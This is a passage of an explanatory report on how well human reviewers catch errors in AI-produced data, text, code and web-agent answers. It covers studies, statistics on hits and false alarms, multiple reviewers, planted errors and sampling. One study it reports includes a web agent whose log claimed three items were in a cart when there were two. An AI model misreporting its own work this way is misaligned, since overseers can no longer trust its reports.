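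The comparison with document review is loose. A double jump lasts only a moment, so one lapse of attention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening differs because the image stays until the reader moves on. The manager can also reread a summary or take a break, though someone with 300 summaries to review may do neither.

In the deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues, accuracy did not measurably rise or fall over the 20 speeches. In their earlier experiment, which had 32 speeches and gave feedback after each one, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per speech, or nearly four points from first to last. Practice may outweigh fatigue over a few dozen items, but neither experiment was long enough to show what happens after several hundred.

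Finding one flaw can also make people miss the next. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, describe three explanations from earlier research. People may be satisfied with the first target and stop, they may then look only for similar targets, or remembering the first may leave them less attention for the rest. A manager who finds a wrong date in a summary might therefore sign off that summary, search the others only for wrong dates, or read on less attentively while still thinking about the date.

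Research on these misses mostly concerns two targets in one image, such as two abnormalities in an X-ray. The closest parallel is two errors in the same summary. No published experiment with AI outputs appears to have measured whether an error in summary 3 makes a manager more likely to miss one in summary 8.

Li and colleagues' own experiments suggest that rereading helps more when misses are random. They showed people each display of letters twice, mixed in among hundreds of others, and asked whether it contained a T. When the letters were clear, the misses were essentially random, as missing a T once did not make people more likely to miss it again. Someone who randomly overlooks 10% of errors on each reading would overlook only about 1% on both. When the letters were faint, people were more likely to miss a T they had missed before. Similarly, a second reading should catch a wrong date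 that the manager skipped over, but not an accounting mistake that the manager doesn't know enough to recognise.

### "At least one is flawed" in a batch of several hundred

As the example with a 5% error rate showed, the warning "at least one is flawed" tells a reviewer much more about a small batch than about a large one, so it can counteract low prevalence only in small batches. In general, if each of n outputs independently has a chance p of being flawed, the warning raises that chance to

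p / [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

| Usual share of flawed outputs | Warned batch of 10 | Warned batch of 50 | Warned batch of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Drivers in the experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues missed 57% of hazards at 1% prevalence and 37% at 10%. If a warning works as well as experiencing the higher prevalence, it could help considerably in a batch of ten, but there is almost nothing to gain in a batch of 300.

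It is uncertain how far a warning can replace experience. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations from experience affect search differently than expectations from instructions. A reviewer who has just read 200 sound outputs also has strong firsthand evidence that flaws are rare.

Explaining the low-prevalence effect to reviewers doesn't seem to be enough. Kosovicheva and colleagues told half the drivers in their final experiment that people often miss rare events, and urged them to look for the rare hazards. These drivers did no better than the rest, though with 16 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The message gave them no reason to think hazards were any more common.

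Warning reviewers that a batch contains "at least one" flawed output also gives them a reason to stop early, because finding one confirms the warning. If 1% of outputs are flawed, a batch of ten with at least one flawed output contains 1.05 on average, so a reviewer who stops after finding one will rarely miss another. A batch of 300 with at least one contains about 3.2 on average, so stopping after the first misses about two-thirds of them. A reviewer who stops after wrongly flagging a sound output misses all of them.

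## How well do people find errors in AI-produced data, text, code and agent work?

In recent experiments, people missed between about a third and three-fifths of the errors in company data, web agents' answers and computer code that an AI had produced or seemed to have produced. How often they flagged sound work as wrong is less certain, because some researchers gave reviewers only flawed outputs and others didn't report what reviewers did with sound ones. The checks ranged from reading a short school exercise to testing a program for ten minutes or more.

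### Grades labelled as coming from an AI

The simplest check was in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which showed 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise each. Each exercise came with a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. Some exercises had four correct answers and deserved an 8, while others had one correct answer and deserved a 2.

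About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest read that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. They describe no warning that the original grade might be wrong.

| First grade | Fair grade | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
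|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. By this measure, teachers removed about half of the error when the grade was too harsh and a little over a third when it was too lenient. Some of the remaining error may have been deliberate. Several teachers commented that illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances affect how they grade, so a teacher who gave a weak exercise a 4 may have meant to be generous.

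When the grade was too harsh, the AI label widened the distance by 22% in a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. By either measure, the label mattered much less than the presence of a wrong grade, because teachers also left a good part of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

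Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes teachers as less likely to correct a harsh grade from an AI. The average distance doesn't show that directly. An average of 1.5 points could mean that every teacher moved halfway to the fair grade, or that half corrected it fully and half left it alone, so it can't be converted into a hit rate. The experiment also can't show false accusations, because no teacher saw a fair first grade.

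Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. In the statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. But Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though by less when the grade was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so those who had accepted the grader's grade had a reason to rate the grader well. The explanation is plausible but not well established.

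The same caution applies to the finding that the AI label had a statistically significant effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but not on those who were older, had no postgraduate degree or felt less confident. Some of these differences between groups could be due to chance.

### Figures taken from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) mixed correct and incorrect outputs, so its experiment can show both when people accept incorrect figures and when they reject correct ones. In it, 2,784 people in the US checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, one at a time. Above each table was the AI's figure for a certain year and "scope", a category such as direct emissions or emissions from purchased electricity, and the person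 had to say whether the figure was correct.

The researchers wrote the figures themselves, without AI, and copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Participants saw one correct and one incorrect example during the instructions, so they knew that the supposed AI could be wrong.

The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. On average, people judged about 67% of these correctly, but accuracy varied greatly between tables.

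| The AI's figure | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with a slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Wrong, taken from another year or scope in the table | about 77% |
| Wrong under the rules for which figures count | 31% |
| Correct, but only someone who knows how companies count electricity emissions could tell | 21% |

If the four wrong figures were one slip, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one breach of the rules, these results imply that people missed about 33% of the wrong figures and rejected about 33% of the correct ones, a d′ of only about 0.9. Without the two hardest tables, these estimates fall to 21% and 10%, and d′ rises to about 2.1. The same people therefore reviewed some figures quite well but were close to useless on others.

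People who started with three wrong figures were hardly more suspicious afterwards than people who started with three correct ones. They may have already had a settled opinion of AI, or they may have judged each table separately.

Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues present this as a drawback of the extra work, and it is one for an employer who mainly wants to avoid missed errors. But participants who had to supply the value were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors. While looking for the right value, some people may have found that the AI's figure was correct.

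Half the participants were offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but the results by table suggest that some participants didn't know the accounting rules, so trying harder wouldn't have helped them find breaches.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views rejected more of the AI's figures, both wrong and correct, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably.

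The sceptics may just have been more willing to call a figure wrong, which would tend to raise their accuracy here because four of the seven figures were wrong. An employer who picks sceptical reviewers can expect fewer missed errors but more false alarms.

### Two experiment designs, one of them flawed

In another recent study, reviewers had a batch of two texts and knew that one contained a flaw. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and used an AI to make a second version of each with one added flaw. For example, in a flawed version, one method might get more tuning than its competitor. The descriptions were typically about 1,050 words long, and the change affected about 2% of the text.

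The study mainly tested AI models, but people with graduate training in machine learning also reviewed 210 of the pairs. They knew that each pair contained an original and an altered version. They saw the two in random order with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or answered that it was unclear. They then learned which version was altered and what the intended flaw was, and judged whether the flaw was real and serious enough to matter.

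The reviewers accepted the flaw in 166 pairs and rejected or doubted it in 44. The sample contained a large share of pairs that the strongest AI models got wrong, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all their pairs contain a valid flaw. That figure describes the quality of the test rather than the reviewers' accuracy, and the researchers state that their procedure was not meant to measure how well people do unaided.

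The result still matters for measuring reviewers because it shows how uncertain an answer key can be. In most of the 44 pairs, the reviewer agreed that the change altered the experiment but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. Some saw the change as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. If 14% of pairs have no valid answer, a reviewer who guessed on those and was right about all the remaining pairs would agree with the key only about 93% of the time. Only one person reviewed each pair, so nobody knows how often two experts would have disagreed.

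The reviewers also had help that people rarely get at work. The highlighting marked the twenty or so words that mattered, and the original showed them what a sound version looked like. A manager with ten summaries of ten different reports has no second version of any summary to compare it with. Such a comparison seems to help a lot, because every AI model that Ebadian and colleagues tested did worse, by 4 to 19 percentage points, when it had to score each design separately.

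### Answers from a web agent

An AI's output is harder to check when the AI took many steps to produce it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. A person can follow its work through Magentic-UI, an interface that lists and summarises its plan and actions and stores screenshots. The researchers ran three studies with 12 people in each.

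In the first, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work as they saw fit. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it went four times a year. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had failed to find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

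Another task was to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts were clearly wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant section. In a third task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed this, although the cart contained only two.

The second study came closer to a standard review. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. Each person judged nine answers, six of them wrong, using three displays that the researchers had made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a text with links to screenshots as evidence. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement met.

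| Display | Wrong answers misjudged | Right answers misjudged | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 61% | 8% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 48% | 17% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 35% | 0% | 8.7 minutes |

Overall, people misjudged 48% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about +0.7, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent but leaned strongly towards accepting answers. These figures are rough because there were only 36 judgments of right answers, and for some questions the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct response. Each display also had its own three questions, so the flowchart may just have had harder ones.

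Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did have a weakness of its own. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's procedure had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. For example, an agent can look up the right museum on the right website and still read the price for the wrong day.

For the third study, the researchers developed the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. With 12 participants, a moderate improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than before, by 0.85 standard deviations.

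### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can run an AI's code to see whether it works, which ought to make errors easier to find. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used an AI coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect and failed an automatic check that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements.

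Participants had to pass the automatic check before handing in their work. Everyone received a general warning in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, reread the requirements and question the agent.

They repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the other attempts failed.

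| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| They made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| They tested for particular problems, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Their test exposed the defect, but they didn't realise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it | 4 |
| They repaired it | 28 |

Lack of effort explains little of this, since people did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. The most common failure was a check that could never have exposed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Examples without a refund would have given the right total, while an example with a charge and an equal refund would have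 revealed the error, because the total should have been zero.

Participants were usually confident in code that still contained a silent defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. They were barely more confident when they had repaired the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they repaired the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But finding a defect may make people feel they were thorough, and these ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

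More skilled programmers repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they repaired then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant to the task and they recognised more of the defects, though they didn't check more often. One participant learned of an unexpected failure, suspected a trap and became more careful. The feedback seems to have acted as a warning that improved detection, although practice could also have contributed.

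Some of the improvement could also have come from reviewers becoming more suspicious of all code, correct or not. Dissanayake and colleagues included 72 tasks with correct code but don't report how often reviewers wrongly flagged it as faulty.

An obvious failure may have had a similar but shorter effect. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and overall, participants did no better with silent defects after an obvious failure than before one (40% against 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues say the result suggests that people relax again quickly.

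### What makes an AI error hard to see

Results vary more by error than by group of reviewers. People corrected 75% of the silent defects in the billing task, but only 8% in another task by the same agent. In the emissions figures, reviewers caught 82% of simple slips and 31% of rule breaches. The average hit rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose to plant.

The differences are partly due to where the evidence is. A confused digit is easy to catch when the correct number is in the table just below. A figure from the wrong year is nearly as easy, although the reviewer also has to compare the column heading. The breach of the rules was harder to catch, even though the rules were printed on every screen, because the reviewer had to apply them to an unfamiliar table. Reviewers can thus have the evidence available and still fail to use it, as did the programmers who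 overlooked a defect in their own test results.

Some errors can be found only by comparing many cases. The trade publication DHInsights reports on experiments in which doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. To find such an error, a doctor would have to compare recoveries with and without treatment across all the patients. In one experiment, the patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors judged that it worked. They were no better at noticing the AI's errors than people without medical training had been in an earlier study.

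In other cases, the evidence reviewers use comes from the AI itself. The participant who trusted the log of the pizza order checked the log but not the cart. Similarly, some programmers asked the agent to review its own code. A manager who checks an AI summary against the AI's own list of key points would find only the places where the two disagree, and would miss any mistake that was in both.

Omissions pose a different problem because nothing on the page looks wrong. If a summary gives sales of 40 million, the manager can look up the number, but to notice that the summary leaves out a lawsuit mentioned on page 60 of the report, the manager has to read the report or already know about the lawsuit. The recipe list had this kind of flaw, since every dish on it could be a real tuna appetizer while others were missing. Unstated assumptions are similar. The agent that priced the aquarium passes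 assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents can get other prices, and only two of the twelve participants noticed.

Reviewers can find omissions more easily if they decide beforehand what a complete output should contain. The display with requirements and assumptions does something like this, and one participant preferred it because it was the only one that showed what the agent couldn't find. Participants also misjudged the fewest answers with this display, though its questions were different from those used with the other displays.

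Omissions are not always hard to find, though. People repaired the code that ignored refunds more often than any other silent defect. The requirements mentioned refunds, so anyone who went through the requirements one by one had a reason to test for refunds. None of these researchers planted the same flaw as both an insertion and an omission, which would measure the difference directly.

The time a proper check takes also matters, but its effect is harder to isolate. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed one. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect. With the emissions tables, where there was little or nothing to repair, people spent an average of 55 seconds whether or not they judged the figure correctly.

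Extra time seems to help only if reviewers know how to use it. A programmer, for example, can try cases that the automatic check didn't cover. Programmers spent 62% of their time not typing when they repaired a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which an employer who monitors only keyboard activity would mistake for idleness.

People also decide whether a check is worth the time. Three participants in the first web-agent study had doubts about the agent's actions but chose not to investigate. One programmer said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have taken more care with serious ones. That may be true, but long batches also give conscientious reviewers a reason to skip or shorten checks. At 10.8 minutes each, 50 short programs would take nine hours to check. A reviewer with half that time could spend about 5.4 minutes on each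 program, slightly less than participants spent on the defects they missed.

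## Can second reviewers, planted errors and sampling make the verdict on a batch reliable?

Additional reviewers can make the verdict on a batch much more reliable, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Planted errors and sampling mainly help an employer estimate how many flaws the reviewers missed and decide whether the batch is good enough to use. They catch few flaws by themselves.

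### What several reviewers do to hits and false accusations

The manager who catches 70% of flawed summaries and accuses 10% of sound ones could be joined by colleagues who are equally good and judge independently. The employer then needs a rule for combining their judgments. If one accusation from two reviewers is enough, a flawed summary gets through only when both miss it, so the hit rate rises to 1 − 0.3², or 91%, but the false accusation rate also rises, to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If both must accuse, the rates are 0.7² and 0.1², or 49% and 1%. If at least two of three must accuse, the hit rate is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%, and the same formula gives a false accusation rate of 3%.

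| Rule | Hit rate (h) | False accusation rate (f) | Exact identification, 20 outputs with one flaw | Chance of accusing at least one sound output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 9% | 86% |
| Either of two | 91% | 19% | 2% | 98% |
| Both of two | 49% | 1% | 40% | 17% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 3% | 46% | 42% |

The "either" rule catches the most flaws but almost never identifies exactly the right summary. It suits an employer who can easily recheck whatever the reviewers flag. Only the majority rule improves both rates, raising d′ from 1.8 to 2.7.

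A majority vote catches fewer flaws than a single reviewer if each reviewer misses most of them, as happened with the students who looked for cancerous cells. If independent reviewers each caught 39% of flaws, the rate at which programmers repaired silent defects, a majority of three would catch only 34%, while two reviewers would catch 63% between them.

With three reviewers, the third can read only the summaries on which the other two disagree, about four in a batch of 20. The "both" rule requires even less extra reading, because the colleague reads only the summaries the manager flagged, on average 2.6 out of 20. But a colleague who knows that the manager flagged a summary may defer to that judgment. Mixing in some summaries that the manager passed would hide which ones were flagged.

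A second reviewer may find more flaws by reading new summaries than by checking the same ones as the first reviewer. Suppose ten of 100 summaries are wrong, and the manager and a colleague each have time to read 50. If they split the 100, they find seven of the wrong ones on average. If they both read the same 50 and flag any summary that either finds suspicious, they find four or five and leave half the batch unread.

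### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Real reviewers are rarely independent, because some flaws are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose that three-quarters of the flaws are wrong figures and the rest are omissions. Each reviewer catches 90% of the wrong figures but only 10% of the omissions. The average hit rate is still 70%, but two reviewers together now catch 79% of the flaws instead of 91%, and it takes ten reviewers to reach 91%. If their false accusations are independent, at least one of the ten will accuse a sound summary 65% of the time.

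Reviewers can also make the same false accusations. Suppose one sound summary in ten contains an odd-looking but correct number, and each reviewer accuses such a summary 82% of the time and other sound ones 2% of the time. The average f is still 10%, but a majority of three would accuse 9% of sound summaries, compared with 3% if the reviewers' false accusations were independent. With both kinds of shared mistake, the majority would achieve exact identification in only 12% of batches of 20, hardly better than one reviewer's 9%.

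The deepfake study by Postiglione and colleagues shows how much pooling ratings can help. One group of 100 people judged videos from DF40, a standard research collection, and another group of 100 judged home recordings. Each person rated 60 clips from a pool of 1,000 on a scale from "definitely authentic" to "definitely a deepfake". The researchers averaged the ratings for each clip, giving more weight to people who had been more accurate on the other clips. They did the same with 95 automated detectors.

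| Judges | DF40, individual accuracy | DF40, pooled | Home videos, individual accuracy | Home videos, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 89% | 78% | 93% |
| Automated detectors | 61% | 87% | 54% | 61% |
| People and detectors together | – | 94% | – | 92% |

About six people rated each DF40 clip, and their averaged ratings were right 89% of the time. Six independent judges with the same individual accuracy would do equally well by majority vote, if a coin toss settled ties. This match doesn't prove that the raters were independent, because averaged ratings carry more information than votes, so independent raters should have done somewhat better.

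The detectors clearly shared mistakes. On the home videos, a majority vote of 95 independent detectors with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 77% of the time. The actual pool was right 61% of the time, roughly the same as 13 independent detectors would be. The 95 detectors were variants of 32 designs, trained on three collections in which people mostly face the camera in good light. Adding them to the human pool helped on DF40 but not on the home videos.

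Postiglione and colleagues also report that people and detectors never made a confident error on the same video. This is weak evidence that the two tend to fail on different videos, because with so few confident errors among hundreds of videos, even independent judges would almost never have failed on the same one. After pooling, people made 19 confident errors on DF40 and detectors made one, and on the home videos the counts were eight and seven. The combined pool made no confident errors, partly because it averaged the two groups' ratings equally, which usually turned one group's confident mistake into a hesitant one.

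AI reviewers are likely to make similar criticisms to one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Criticisms were similar in about 20% of comparisons between two AI reviewers, against roughly 5–8% of comparisons between two people or between a person and an AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), AI models also tended to name the same limitations in cancer research papers, while experts named different and complementary ones. A person and an AI may therefore make a better pair than two AIs, if both are reasonably good at the task.

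### Planted errors

The calculations so far take the manager's h and f as known. An employer can estimate h by planting known errors in some of the summaries and counting how many the manager finds. Estimating f requires summaries that someone has already confirmed to be sound. (The medical images with known answers in the experiment by Epping and colleagues could have served both purposes.)

A few planted errors are not enough to estimate the hit rate precisely. If the manager finds 14 out of 20, the estimated hit rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to 60–78%.

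Airports have used this method for decades. Their X-ray machines occasionally project a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Regulations in many countries require the system, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the planted image. The planted threats also make targets less rare, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect.

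Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many a screener must see before the scores reliably separate good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck in which threats each one saw. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences, such as sending someone for retraining, and reaching that level took 214 planted threats on average.

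Offices would struggle to collect that many. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to check about 3,400 bags to see 100 planted threats. At that rate, a manager who reviews 300 summaries a year would need more than 11 years. The employer could plant errors more often, but the manager would get used to finding them and might catch a larger share of errors than in ordinary work.

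Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a smuggled item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the planted threats. So the scores are useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate the share of real threats a screener would find.

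Some planted threats look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. But the researchers estimated that removing this clue would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered more, because the system often put threats in nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray. Leaving out these simple images lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

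Errors planted in AI outputs should go in difficult places as well as easy ones. If an employer only changes a sales figure on the first page of a summary, the test measures only how well the manager catches changed figures on first pages. Planted errors also have to be clear errors, and perhaps one in seven of those that Ebadian and colleagues planted were not.

Software engineers have tried to use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose the manager finds 18 of 20 planted errors and 27 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the manager has caught about 90% of the natural errors too, so there were about 30 and three remain. But if the manager catches only 60% of natural errors, there were 45, and 18 remain. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites earlier researchers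 who found the method inaccurate because planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones.

Airport screening also shows the danger of recording only hits. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarm rates, because the system didn't separate false alarms from bags that screeners rightly stopped for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. They therefore couldn't tell whether a high score reflected skill or a readiness to flag bags. Feedback can also mislead screeners, who may conclude that a bag is safe when they learn that a suspicious object is not a planted threat. Similarly, if an employer tells a manager that a suspected error was not planted, the manager may drop a correct accusation.

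### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A single reviewer's count can't show how many errors remain, since a short list may mean clean work or poor reviewing. Two reviewers can give an estimate without planted errors, by a method called capture–recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked.

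With errors, the formula is

N = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors that each reviewer found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the manager finds 14 errors, a colleague finds 12, and eight are the same. The colleague found eight of the manager's 14, which suggests a hit rate of 57%. If the colleague also found 57% of all errors, there must be 12/0.57, or 21. The two lists together contain 18, so about three remain.

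The lists must contain only real errors. If each reviewer in this example also listed four false alarms that the other did not, and nobody removed them, the estimate would rise from 21 to 36.

When reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 errors with the mix described earlier, and each reviewer catches 90% of the wrong figures and 10% of the omissions. Each reviewer finds about 70 errors and 61 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 80. The two lists together contain 79 errors, so only one seems to be missing when 21 actually are.

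Briand and colleagues tested six versions of the method with software professionals at NASA, who had looked for errors in requirements documents. They formed every possible team from the people who had read each document and compared each team's estimate with the known number of errors. The estimates were usually too low. No version was accurate enough for teams of fewer than four. For teams of four or five, the best versions allowed for some errors being harder to find than others, and their estimates were typically off by 5–16%. They may have been further off than that, because the known total for some documents included only errors that were found later in development.

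The team had hoped to correct the low estimates by a fixed percentage based on past inspections. In *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*, a 2000 journal article, they report that this correction has theoretical limits, which their data confirmed.

When reviewers are good at different things, the estimate is too high instead. In the comparison of experts and AI models, a human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of those and three others. The formula gives 4 × 4/1, or 16 errors, with nine still undiscovered. If the two lists had shared one more error, the estimate would have been eight. Pairing a person with an AI is therefore a good way to find errors, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many remain.

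Sometimes nobody can tell whether two reviewers found the same error, for example if they record only a count for each summary. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the counts can be enough to estimate the number of errors. The reviewers' hit rates can be estimated from how strongly their counts rise and fall together across summaries. The estimated number of errors per summary is the product of the two average counts divided by their covariance, which measures how they vary together. But the method works only if errors fall at random. If some summaries are much worse than others, the counts move together for that reason as well, and the estimate comes out too low.

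### Judging a large batch from a sample

Manufacturers often inspect a random sample instead of the whole batch. They set a limit on the number of defects in the sample and reject the batch if the inspector finds more, which is known as acceptance sampling. The usual plans assume that inspectors make no mistakes. With a fallible one, the share of outputs accused, p′, differs from the share that are flawed, p:

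p′ = ph + (1 − p)f

Suppose a manager checks 50 summaries from a batch of several thousand, with an h of 70% and an f of only 2%. If the employer rejects the batch after any flag, a flawless batch passes only if the manager flags none of the 50 summaries, which has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Allowing up to three flags solves this problem but lets many flawed batches through.

| Flawed outputs in the batch | Passes if the employer allows no accusations | Passes if the employer allows three | Passes if no accusation survives a recheck |
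|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 98% | 100% |
| 5% | 6% | 72% | 17% |
| 10% | 1% | 35% | 3% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 4% | under 0.1% |

In the last column, a specialist rechecks every accused summary, and the employer rejects the batch if even one is wrong. If the specialist makes no mistakes, this plan never rejects a flawless batch and still rejects most batches in which 5% of summaries are flawed. The specialist has few summaries to recheck, because a sample of 50 produces on average only one accusation if the batch is flawless and fewer than three if 5% of its summaries are flawed. Where careful rechecks are possible, this plan is usually better than raising the number of accusations allowed.

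Some flawed batches still pass because the manager misses 30% of flaws, and the specialist never sees those. Fewer would pass with a larger sample. If the sample were 100 summaries instead of 50, a batch with 5% of its summaries flawed would pass the plan with rechecking only about 3% of the time.

### Correcting the flaw rate

An employer may want to know how many outputs are flawed, rather than just accept or reject the batch. Rearranging the formula for p′ gives

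p = (p′ − f) / (h − f)

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed this correction for medical tests, where the raw share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI models that grade other AI outputs, with h and f estimated from human-labelled outputs.

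If the manager accuses three of the 50 summaries, p′ is 6% and the corrected flaw rate is 0.04/0.68, or 5.9%. The correction is small only because the missed flaws and false accusations happen to nearly cancel out here. The estimate is also very uncertain. Even if h and f are exactly right, the 95% interval for the flaw rate runs from almost zero to about 21%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the result depends mostly on f when flaws are rare. If the manager's f were 4% instead of 2%, the same three accusations would give a flaw rate of 3.0%. The study of AI reviewers of scientific papers used an AI to decide whether two criticisms were similar, with a hit rate of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. With those rates, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

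The correction also becomes unstable when the reviewer barely distinguishes flawed outputs from sound ones, so that h and f are close together, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With an h of 30% and an f of 20%, each additional percentage point of accusations raises the estimated flaw rate by ten points.

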